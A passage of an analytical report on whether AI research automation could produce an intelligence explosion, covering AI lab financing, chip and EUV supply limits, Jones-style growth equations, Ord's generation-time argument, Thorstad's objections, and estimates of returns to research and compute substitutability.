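Revenue would have to pay for anything beyond that. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold by the spring of 2026. By the end of September the annual rate had fallen to 5.5-fold, and revenue had reached about $100 billion a year. The Week reports an estimate that AI companies would need $3.5 trillion a year in revenue by 2032 to justify their spending, and calls this unlikely. Growing to that from $100 billion would take about 1.8-fold growth a year for six years, which is much slower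 than the recent pace but would have to last much longer.

Anthropic can pay for its next round of compute more easily than most. Its revenue was $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to Toyo Keizai's *『米国会社四季報』編集長が解説*, a Japanese analysis of its accounts. Its compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. That spending has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI).

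If fourfold annual growth continues, the quarterly bill will be about $40 billion after one year, and revenue would need to rise about 2.4-fold to cover it. After two years, the bill would be $160 billion, and revenue would need to be more than nine times its present level. Recent growth makes both revenue increases seem possible. After a third year, the bill would be about $2.6 trillion on an annual basis, more than four times what the four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

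Anthropic could also spend less. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian business report, says that 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers. The rest paid for training, research and free users. A company in that position can survive a shortage of money by cutting research, but those cuts would slow AI progress.

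OpenAI depends more on outside funding. Világgazdaság, citing The Information, reports that the company may burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, on revenue of $35 billion.

Borrowing fills part of the gap. The Week reported that the four large technology companies had borrowed $214 billion so far in 2026, up from $83 billion in all of 2025. Világgazdaság puts borrowing by the largest cloud and data-centre companies at $279 billion and all AI-related debt at more than $500 billion. The totals differ because they cover different companies and dates, but both sources show the largest companies borrowing more than two and a half times as much as in 2025.

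Investors' mood was improving in December 2026, but Világgazdaság reported continuing risks from rising bond yields, sharper competition and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had stayed high, which makes it harder for companies to raise money.

Over three months, the extra interest lenders demanded rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, compared with 1.78 points for Oracle. Companies with large profits from other businesses were better placed.

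A loss of confidence in AI would also hurt many people who never lent to these companies. AI-linked companies have gained around $27 trillion in market value since ChatGPT appeared and now make up around 30% of all US shares by value, according to The Week.

The links between Anthropic and SpaceX show how trouble at one company could reach another. SpaceX rents about 325,000 AI chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, which Toyo Keizai calculates is about 25% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Inc. Russia, citing a Reuters account of Anthropic's draft prospectus, reports that Anthropic has also committed at least $518 billion to compute over roughly ten years and must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, the fixed part is about $41 billion a year, which is close to what Anthropic already spends and well below its current revenue, so it becomes dangerous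 only if revenue falls.

Money had not run out by December 2026. Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November, raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But one unusually successful company doesn't show that weaker ones can keep borrowing. An economic crisis could still interrupt the scale-up before a chip shortage does, and Todd thinks such a crisis could delay larger training runs by several years.

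### Whether high prices can loosen the physical limits

If AI earns enough, buyers can pay to expand the supply of chips and power. Rising prices have already begun to give suppliers a reason to expand. Todd says the price of renting compute used to fall about 30% a year but rose 30% in four months in early 2026. Dylan Patel knew of AI companies that had agreed to rent Nvidia's H100 chip for two to three years at $2.40 an hour, when the chip was already several years old and cost its owners about $1.40 an hour to provide.

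The scarcest equipment, EUV lithography machines, costs little compared with the data centres that depend on it. Dylan Patel calculates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips requires about two million EUV exposures a year. One machine handles roughly 75 silicon wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so about three and a half machines are enough. They cost around $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs around $50 billion, so doubling their price would add only about 2% to the cost of the data centre. TSMC's capital spending over the last five years, about $150 billion, is also small compared with the trillions in revenue that AI might earn. Todd adds that AI companies could pay two or three times as much for electricity, because it is only a small part of their costs.

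Higher prices increase supply slowly, however. ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, and Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people there work on them. He also finds that companies further down the chain expect less demand than their customers do, and so expand too late. An EUV machine arrives more than a year after a customer orders it.

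ASML's July plan is good evidence that the ceiling can move, and by October the company was considering further expansion, according to a Bits&Chips headline. But a much larger expansion would be needed to keep compute growing threefold a year. If better chips add 30% a year, chip production would have to grow 2.3-fold a year. Even if ASML built about 308 machines in 2029, twice the 154 its new plan implies, the number in use would grow by 56% that year and compute would roughly double. High prices can therefore make the slowdown milder and perhaps later, but they are unlikely to prevent it.

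### How much progress depends on compute

Slower growth in compute would matter less if better methods produced most of the gains in capability. At Todd's rates, fourfold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, efficiency accounts for about 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would raise its share to about 56%. The lower end of MIRI's broader range, 16-fold, would raise it to two thirds.

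Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the unit in which developers measure training compute. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute the company used.

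Todd's figures imply that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations therefore used less than five times as much compute, although it came out about three years later and could do far more. If training compute had grown fourfold a year, it would have risen 64-fold in that time. Extra training compute explains only a small part of the improvement between these models.

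Kaplan's statement about "most" of the year's releases may not apply to the largest models. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov points out under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading explanation for Mythos being so far ahead of the trend is that Anthropic gave it a much larger initial training run. More compute still makes models more capable, even if Anthropic has lately gained more from better methods.

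Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with what he wrote about algorithms. Researchers usually test a new method by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. Most ideas fail, and some that succeed in a small model bring no benefit in a large one. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many tests, or the same number of tests on models that take ten times as much compute. Todd notes that with enough compute, researchers can even search for better algorithms by brute force.

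How much this matters depends partly on whether the benefits of good ideas are visible at small scale. One influential result suggests that those of the most important ideas are not. The *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises experiments that, when extrapolated to the largest recent training runs, attribute 91% of the efficiency gains in initial training to two changes. One replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Both bring larger gains as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Extending the trend to the amount of compute used when the transformer first appeared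 in 2017 gives a factor of about 91.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) presents a more hopeful view of progress with limited compute. Its experiments trained small language models with and without several well-known improvements. The paper agrees that the transformer depended on large amounts of compute, but it attributes a large part of the gains in language models to methods that also help small ones. Examples are FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the transformer's main calculations, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Researchers could test such improvements with little compute.

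The two studies mostly concern initial training. Many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, and there is less evidence on how it depends on scale. Kaplan's figures count against the most pessimistic reading, that new methods help little without much larger training runs, because Anthropic greatly improved its models while keeping most of its runs below 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, expects that progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

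Anthropic's total compute nevertheless grew enormously. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, of which about $6.5 billion went to training, research and free users. Annualized, that $6.5 billion is roughly 30 times the 2023 total, and each dollar also bought more computing power. Anthropic's researchers found better algorithms while they had far more chips for experiments every year, so we can't tell from its record how quickly they would have found them with a fixed supply.

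## Growth models: when self-improving research speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a standard equation for how research improves a technology. When AI does the research, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating with some values of the equation's two exponents, even if the stock of chips never grows, while with other values it slows whenever growth in compute slows.

### The research equation

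The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a general model of innovation, and Cunningham and colleagues start from it in their analysis of AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the number of researchers, then

improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is. The exponents λ and β determine whether progress speeds up or fades.

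λ (lambda) reflects how much effort researchers lose by duplicating one another's work. At a value of 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much improvement. At 0.6 they produce only 2^0.6, or about 1.5 times as much, because some of them run the same experiments or spend their time coordinating. Nobody knows what value to expect for copies of an AI. Two participants in the forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* disagreed about it. One argued that copies of an excellent engineer should add output almost in proportion to their number, whereas a company that hires people has to take weaker candidates as it grows. The other accepted this for the first few copies but expected diminishing returns after that.

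β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year, however good the algorithms already are. At 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts that percentage by about a quarter, since 2^−0.4 is 0.76.

Whenever β is above zero, a team of fixed size makes slower and slower progress. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if the team grows too, and in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the team. Jones explained steady technological progress this way, arguing that ideas were getting harder to find but a growing population supplied more people to look for them.

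### When AI does the research

If AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on compute and efficiency. Twice as much compute runs twice as many AI researchers, and so does the same compute with software that needs half as much of it. Writing C for compute, L = C × A. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, substitutes this into Jones's equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

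improvement in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Better algorithms provide more researchers, which raises the exponent on A by λ, but they also leave harder ideas to find, which lowers it by β. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) when compute stays fixed. As algorithms improve, this rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Growth is exactly exponential only if the two are equal.

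The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research, so progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. Davidson describes r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling that total doubles software efficiency one and a half times. The AI workforce then grows by a larger factor than the effort needed for the next doubling, so that doubling comes sooner. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both versions have a threshold of 1, but their values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Davidson's is 1.5.

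The equation makes acceleration look easier than it is, because it leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and assumes that AI already does all the work. Cunningham and colleagues relax the second assumption by multiplying r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. Suppose r is 1.5 but a 1% gain in capability adds only 0.5% to research effort, because people still do much of the work. If capability rises in proportion to efficiency, the product is 0.75 and progress fades. In their rough calibration, the product is currently below 1 but rising.

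Another simplification works in the opposite direction, because progress in the equation increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

### Two cases with the same start

Two examples illustrate the threshold. In both, compute is fixed, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and λ is 0.6.

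In the first example β is 0.4, so the exponent is 1.2. After one doubling there are twice as many AI researchers, who together do 1.52 times as much useful work. Ideas are also harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.76. The growth rate is therefore 1.15 times what it was (1.52 × 0.76), and the next doubling takes 10.4 months. In the second example β is 0.8, so the exponent is 0.8. The difficulty of finding ideas then multiplies the growth rate by 0.57, which outweighs the larger workforce, and the next doubling takes 13.8 months. In each example, every later doubling changes the growth rate by the same factor as the first.

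| Doubling of efficiency | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Sixth | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| Time for all ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

With an exponent of 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 92.7 months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The equation must have stopped describing reality by then, perhaps because algorithms have approached the best that is possible.

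Fading progress can still be substantial, with efficiency improving a thousandfold in 20 years even at an exponent of 0.8. Early on, it can also be hard to distinguish from acceleration, because the timing of the second doubling differs by only about three months between the two cases. Estimates of recent efficiency gains range from threefold to 60-fold a year, so an observer would probably miss the difference.

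A faster starting pace brings all the dates forward proportionally. If efficiency improves threefold a year when AI takes over, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and the accelerating case diverges after 4.9 years. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of chips also makes every stage about 1.5 times as fast, but doesn't change whether progress accelerates or fades.

### Why slower chip growth also slows algorithms

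When β is greater than λ, AI researchers can't keep algorithmic progress going at a steady rate by themselves, but a growing supply of chips can. More compute pushes the growth rate of efficiency up, in proportion to λ, while better algorithms pull it down, in proportion to β−λ. The growth rate settles where these effects balance:

long-run growth in efficiency = λ/(β−λ) × growth in compute

Here growth means doublings per year. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 1.2, so r is 0.5. The multiplier is 0.6/0.6, or 1, so efficiency grows as fast as compute. If compute grows threefold a year, so does efficiency, and Todd's figures for recent years are close to this. The supply of chips may limit compute growth to 1.5-fold a year, in which case efficiency growth eventually falls to 1.5-fold as well.

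When growth slows from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, it falls from 1.58 doublings a year to 0.58, so algorithmic progress slows by 63%. Other values of λ and β change the multiplier but not the percentage fall, as long as β is greater than λ. With human researchers, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce in the long run, so slower workforce growth also slows algorithmic progress in proportion.

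The worked example of the annual chance assumed that the threshold for AI that can take over AI research lies somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. The chance in year five was 11% if only compute slowed and 6% if algorithmic progress slowed at the same time. The equation implies that algorithmic progress would also slow, but later than compute. With λ at 0.6 and β at 1.2, efficiency would still be growing 2.2-fold a year one year after the change in compute growth, 1.9-fold after two years and 1.6-fold after five. The chance in year five would therefore be about 10%, down from 16% in year four. It would stay near 10% for the next two years, because slower growth roughly offsets the shrinking range in which the threshold could lie.

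Automation can greatly speed up progress without causing an explosion, even if r is below 1. Once AI does all the research, the long-run multiplier on workforce growth rises from r to r/(1−r), and that growth comes from chips instead of people. At an r of 0.8, the multiplier is 4. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate of 1.5^4, or about 5-fold a year, which is faster than Todd's estimate of recent progress.

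When r is above 1, research can accelerate without growth in compute. AI that could do all the research would then start an explosion even if it arrived after the scale-up had ended. The argument's deadline would still matter, because slower growth in chips and people would delay such AI.

### Feedback through chips and revenue

AI could improve chips as well as software. The 2026 working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek extends Jones's equation to several technologies that improve one another. In this model, better software provides more AI researchers, who design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who write better software.

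To find the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues arrange the strengths of these effects in a matrix, a grid with one entry for each technology's effect on progress in each of the others. They then calculate the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the strength of the feedback once improvements have circulated through the whole network. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if this number is greater than 1.

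A case with two technologies shows why the network matters. Suppose doubling research effort brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, because both figures are below 1. But the number of AI researchers depends on software multiplied by hardware, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is enough to sustain one. In this simple case, progress accelerates whenever the two returns sum to more than 1.

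Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses these loops to distinguish an explosion driven by software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that needs AI to improve chip production too. Weak returns in software rule out only a software-only explosion, since including hardware makes the threshold easier to reach. Forethought expects the software loop to be the fastest, because it takes only as long as training a new model, and chip production to be the slowest, because companies have to build factories. An explosion that depends on new factories would therefore take years to gather speed unless AI could greatly shorten construction.

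Money creates further feedback. Cunningham and colleagues apply the network model to an economy in which more capable AI produces more output, and some of that output pays for more compute and data. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the sum of three effects exceeds 1:

- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves algorithms.
- More capable AI earns money that buys training compute and data, which make AI more capable directly.
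- More capable AI earns money that buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improves algorithms.

Suppose the algorithmic effect is 0.7. If a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more training compute and data raise capability by 0.4%, then the direct effect of money adds 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If spending on research compute adds another 0.15, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates. The direct effect doesn't involve better algorithms, so if it were strong enough, it could in principle sustain an acceleration without them.

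This changes what counts as an outside input. Spending on a data centre is part of the feedback loop if AI revenue pays for it, but an outside input if investors pay for it in the hope of future profits. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates within individual companies.

Their formula also assumes that a 1% rise in output adds 1% to the flow of new compute and data. That is reasonable for one company, which can buy more chips without affecting the price much, but less so for the whole industry while chip factories are scarce, because some of the extra revenue would then raise the price of chips instead of buying more of them. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their own calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger loops to be slower.

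### The time needed for one round of improvement

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described a simple kind of explosion in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings would take four years in total, at which point speed would become infinite.

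Ord points out that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if rounds of improvement keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. He calls the length of a round the generation time. It includes the time a company needs to design a new model, train it and put it to work before that model can help build the next one. If a round can never take less than some fixed time, only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each brings a finite improvement, so capability can't become infinite in that time, however large the improvements are.

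A minimum generation time keeps efficiency from becoming infinite in the table's accelerating case. If each doubling of efficiency is one round and no round can take less than three months, the rounds get shorter for the first 5.8 years and then stay at three months. Efficiency then grows 16-fold a year. After 7.7 years, when efficiency becomes infinite in the original model, it has doubled 17 times in this one, to about 130,000 times its starting level.

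Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If each round takes three months and successive rounds multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256, efficiency rises about 33,000-fold in the first year and by a far larger factor in the next. The growth rate keeps rising forever, but efficiency is finite at every date. Jones's equation cannot produce such growth, because any exponent above 1 makes efficiency infinite at a finite date. Once Ord allows for separate rounds, an explosion normally takes this form.

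Even without separate rounds, growth keeps speeding up but never reaches infinity if the improvement in A is proportional to A × log(A). Progress could follow this equation if each AI researcher became a little more productive as the total number grew, because researchers benefit from one another's discoveries. In a note to his paper, Ord says the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

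Generation times differ widely between kinds of improvement. An AI agent might take seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Better pretraining methods take months, and a successor to EUV lithography could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI capable, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself also changes.

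Ord thinks an explosion might have four phases. Progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. It then accelerates as AI shortens each round of improvement, and becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, when the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some limit. In practice, the length of the shortest possible round matters more than the fact that growth never becomes infinite. If each round doubles efficiency, a minimum of three months allows 16-fold growth a year, while a minimum of one month allows about 4,000-fold growth. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

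Ord also warns that even a good measurement of r would not settle how an acceleration ends, because that depends on returns at levels of AI that nobody has reached yet. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is evidence against one, but later returns could reverse either result. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind Cunningham's co-authored paper list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and of compute for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

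Change could also be very fast without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did at the old human pace.

### Thorstad's objections and the modellers' replies

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes that growth on this scale is plausible. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence, because growth would have to keep accelerating until AI is far more intelligent than people. Many things grow quickly for a time and then level off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

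Thorstad's main empirical objection is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. Even a small decline in returns would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

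Growth modellers accept this and represent it with β, as Thorstad acknowledges. They reply that the growth in AI labour compounds too. In the accelerating case above, ten doublings of efficiency make ideas so much harder to find that the original workforce would progress at one sixteenth of its original rate. But the workforce is now 1,024 times as large and does 64 times as much useful work, so progress is four times as fast. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from the available data that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

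One of Thorstad's own examples illustrates the reply. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to keep this up rose 18-fold. Research productivity fell steeply, but the technology still doubled about 21 times for about four doublings of effort, which implies an r of roughly 5, far above the threshold. The figure may be too high, because chipmakers also relied on growing investment and on better tools from other industries, and AI software may not have similar returns. Even so, the example shows that research productivity can fall while r is well above 1.

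Thorstad's criticism is more successful against earlier arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could not. Thorstad replies that a single example from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement.

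In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and considered a model in which the effort going into AI rises in proportion to its intelligence, while the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence falls in proportion. In Jones's equation, λ is then 1 and β is 0, so the exponent is 2. Bostrom justified it by supposing that AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort had grown enormously. An explosion in the standard model doesn't need such a strong assumption, but it does need λ to stay above β while efficiency improves many times over.

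The weakest part of the modellers' reply is the assumption that exponents stay constant. In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find at the same rate for ever, so efficiency never reaches a maximum. Thorstad thinks that some widely used algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and that the energy, materials and factories behind better hardware can't all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Ord agrees that a more flexible equation can easily include a ceiling. If algorithms are near such a ceiling, r could be above 1 today and fall below 1 after a few doublings.

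Thorstad also argues that large gains in computing bring much smaller gains in intelligence. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in compute has produced only linear gains in performance.

Ord answers that whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. Elo chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The objection also has little bearing on whether the standard model accelerates, because that model requires only that more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

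It matters more for what an explosion would achieve. A thousandfold gain in efficiency need not make AI a thousand times better at anything else, and Ord himself doubts that even unlimited compute would let current methods succeed at work that can't be scored automatically. Thorstad's case is therefore strongest against an explosion that continues until AI is better than people at everything. For a shorter acceleration, in which efficiency improves a thousandfold before reaching a limit, λ would need to exceed β for only ten doublings.

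## Estimates of returns to research and of possible bottlenecks

In the growth models, AI that takes over research starts a self-sustaining acceleration if r, the returns to software research, is above 1 and nothing else runs short. Published estimates of r for past progress range from well below 1 to about 3. There is even less evidence on whether compute or data would run short.

### Estimating r from past progress

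If algorithmic efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, r is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year divided by the number of times research effort doubles. If both triple every year, each doubling of effort comes with one doubling of efficiency, so r is 1. If effort only doubled each year while efficiency still tripled, r would be about 1.6.

Research effort is hard to measure because it combines people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. Suppose a company spends 40% of its research budget on staff and 60% on compute for experiments. If its staff doubles in a year and its compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold, or 1.72 doublings, the weighted average is 1.43 doublings, which means research effort grows 2.7-fold. This weighting makes sense if companies spend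 money where it helps most.

Cunningham and colleagues also collect estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and the table shows the value of r that each implies. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so effort has probably grown two- to threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples |
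|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training, 2024 estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training, 2026 estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The estimate for small models is weak evidence about the leading companies, which train very large ones. The tenfold estimate is more relevant because it includes the later training behind many recent gains, but using it also requires counting recent growth in research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has lately grown much faster than threefold, r is below the 2.1 in the table.

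Other gaps in the data are just as serious. Staff totals include people who do no research. Companies publish almost nothing on what they spend running AI for their own researchers, and outsiders are unsure how much compute has gone into models since 2024. The method also assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable once AI starts to change the pace of research, when a good estimate would be most useful.

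Earlier work was also inconclusive. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for estimating how research effort turns into new ideas. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the survey found that r could be above 1, though the evidence was imperfect and differed between areas of research. Eth and Davidson thought it more likely that r would be high enough for a runaway loop.

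These writers agree more about β, the difficulty of finding new ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies estimate that progress by a human team of fixed size would not keep accelerating, so β is above zero. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, describes a newer estimate by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and they show that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. A β above zero makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because r is still above 1 if λ is greater than β.

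All these estimates come from years in which companies added researchers and chips together. In a software-only explosion, the AI workforce would grow while the stock of chips stayed the same. An r of 1.5 estimated from those years would then be too high if the extra researchers had too few chips for their experiments.

### How well researchers can replace compute

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' pay. If σ is 2, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 1, it will use twice as much, and if σ is 0, it will use the same amount, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

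A standard formula converts σ into a limit on research. If K is research compute, L is labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, then

research effort = [γK^s + (1−γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ−1)/σ

The table uses this formula with equal weights. Compute stays fixed while AI multiplies the number of researchers.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers |
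|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. With complements, the scarcer input eventually sets the limit. At a σ of 0.5, for example, even infinitely many researchers could only double the research effort. Careful researchers may be able to replace some experiments by designing better ones, testing ideas on small models or dropping bad ideas early. Sceptics reply that researchers still have to run experiments eventually.

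Whitfill and Wu find that, with a fixed stock of chips, an explosion still requires r to exceed 1 if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, acceleration requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Even a fixed team of human researchers would then make ever-faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

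Results in this field can therefore depend heavily on an assumption about σ that few readers would notice. For example, World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* models the wider economy with σ set to 1 and finds that growth becomes explosive once AI has automated only 13% of tasks. The article explains that setting σ to 1 rules out bottlenecks in the tasks that only people can do. With such bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less than the one before, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough.

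### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, the rental price of chips and the amount of research compute. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute.

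Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This comparison gives a σ of 2.58, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Their first calculation assumes that researchers need compute, and their second assumes that they need experiments nearly as large as the company's largest training runs. If a company's research compute and its largest training runs both grow tenfold, each researcher has far more to work with under the first assumption, but under the second the company can run only as many large experiments as before.

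With this change, σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all. The result reverses because training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which they would hardly have done if researchers had been a good substitute.

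Each estimate looks fairly precise. Even with the wider error margins from a simulation, the estimate of 2.58 stays well above 1 and the estimate of −0.10 stays well below it. The choice of assumption creates far more uncertainty than statistical error.

There is some reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were what mattered, including the size of the largest training runs should make no difference once prices are taken into account, but it changes the answer completely. However, the second version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data.

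The ratio may be far too low, since Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ would not change. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade.

The historical data also treat all labour as alike. No company could hire people who thought fifty times as fast or chose experiments much better than the best human researchers. AI might eventually do both and so learn more from each experiment, but the purchases of 2014 to 2024 can't show how much that would help.

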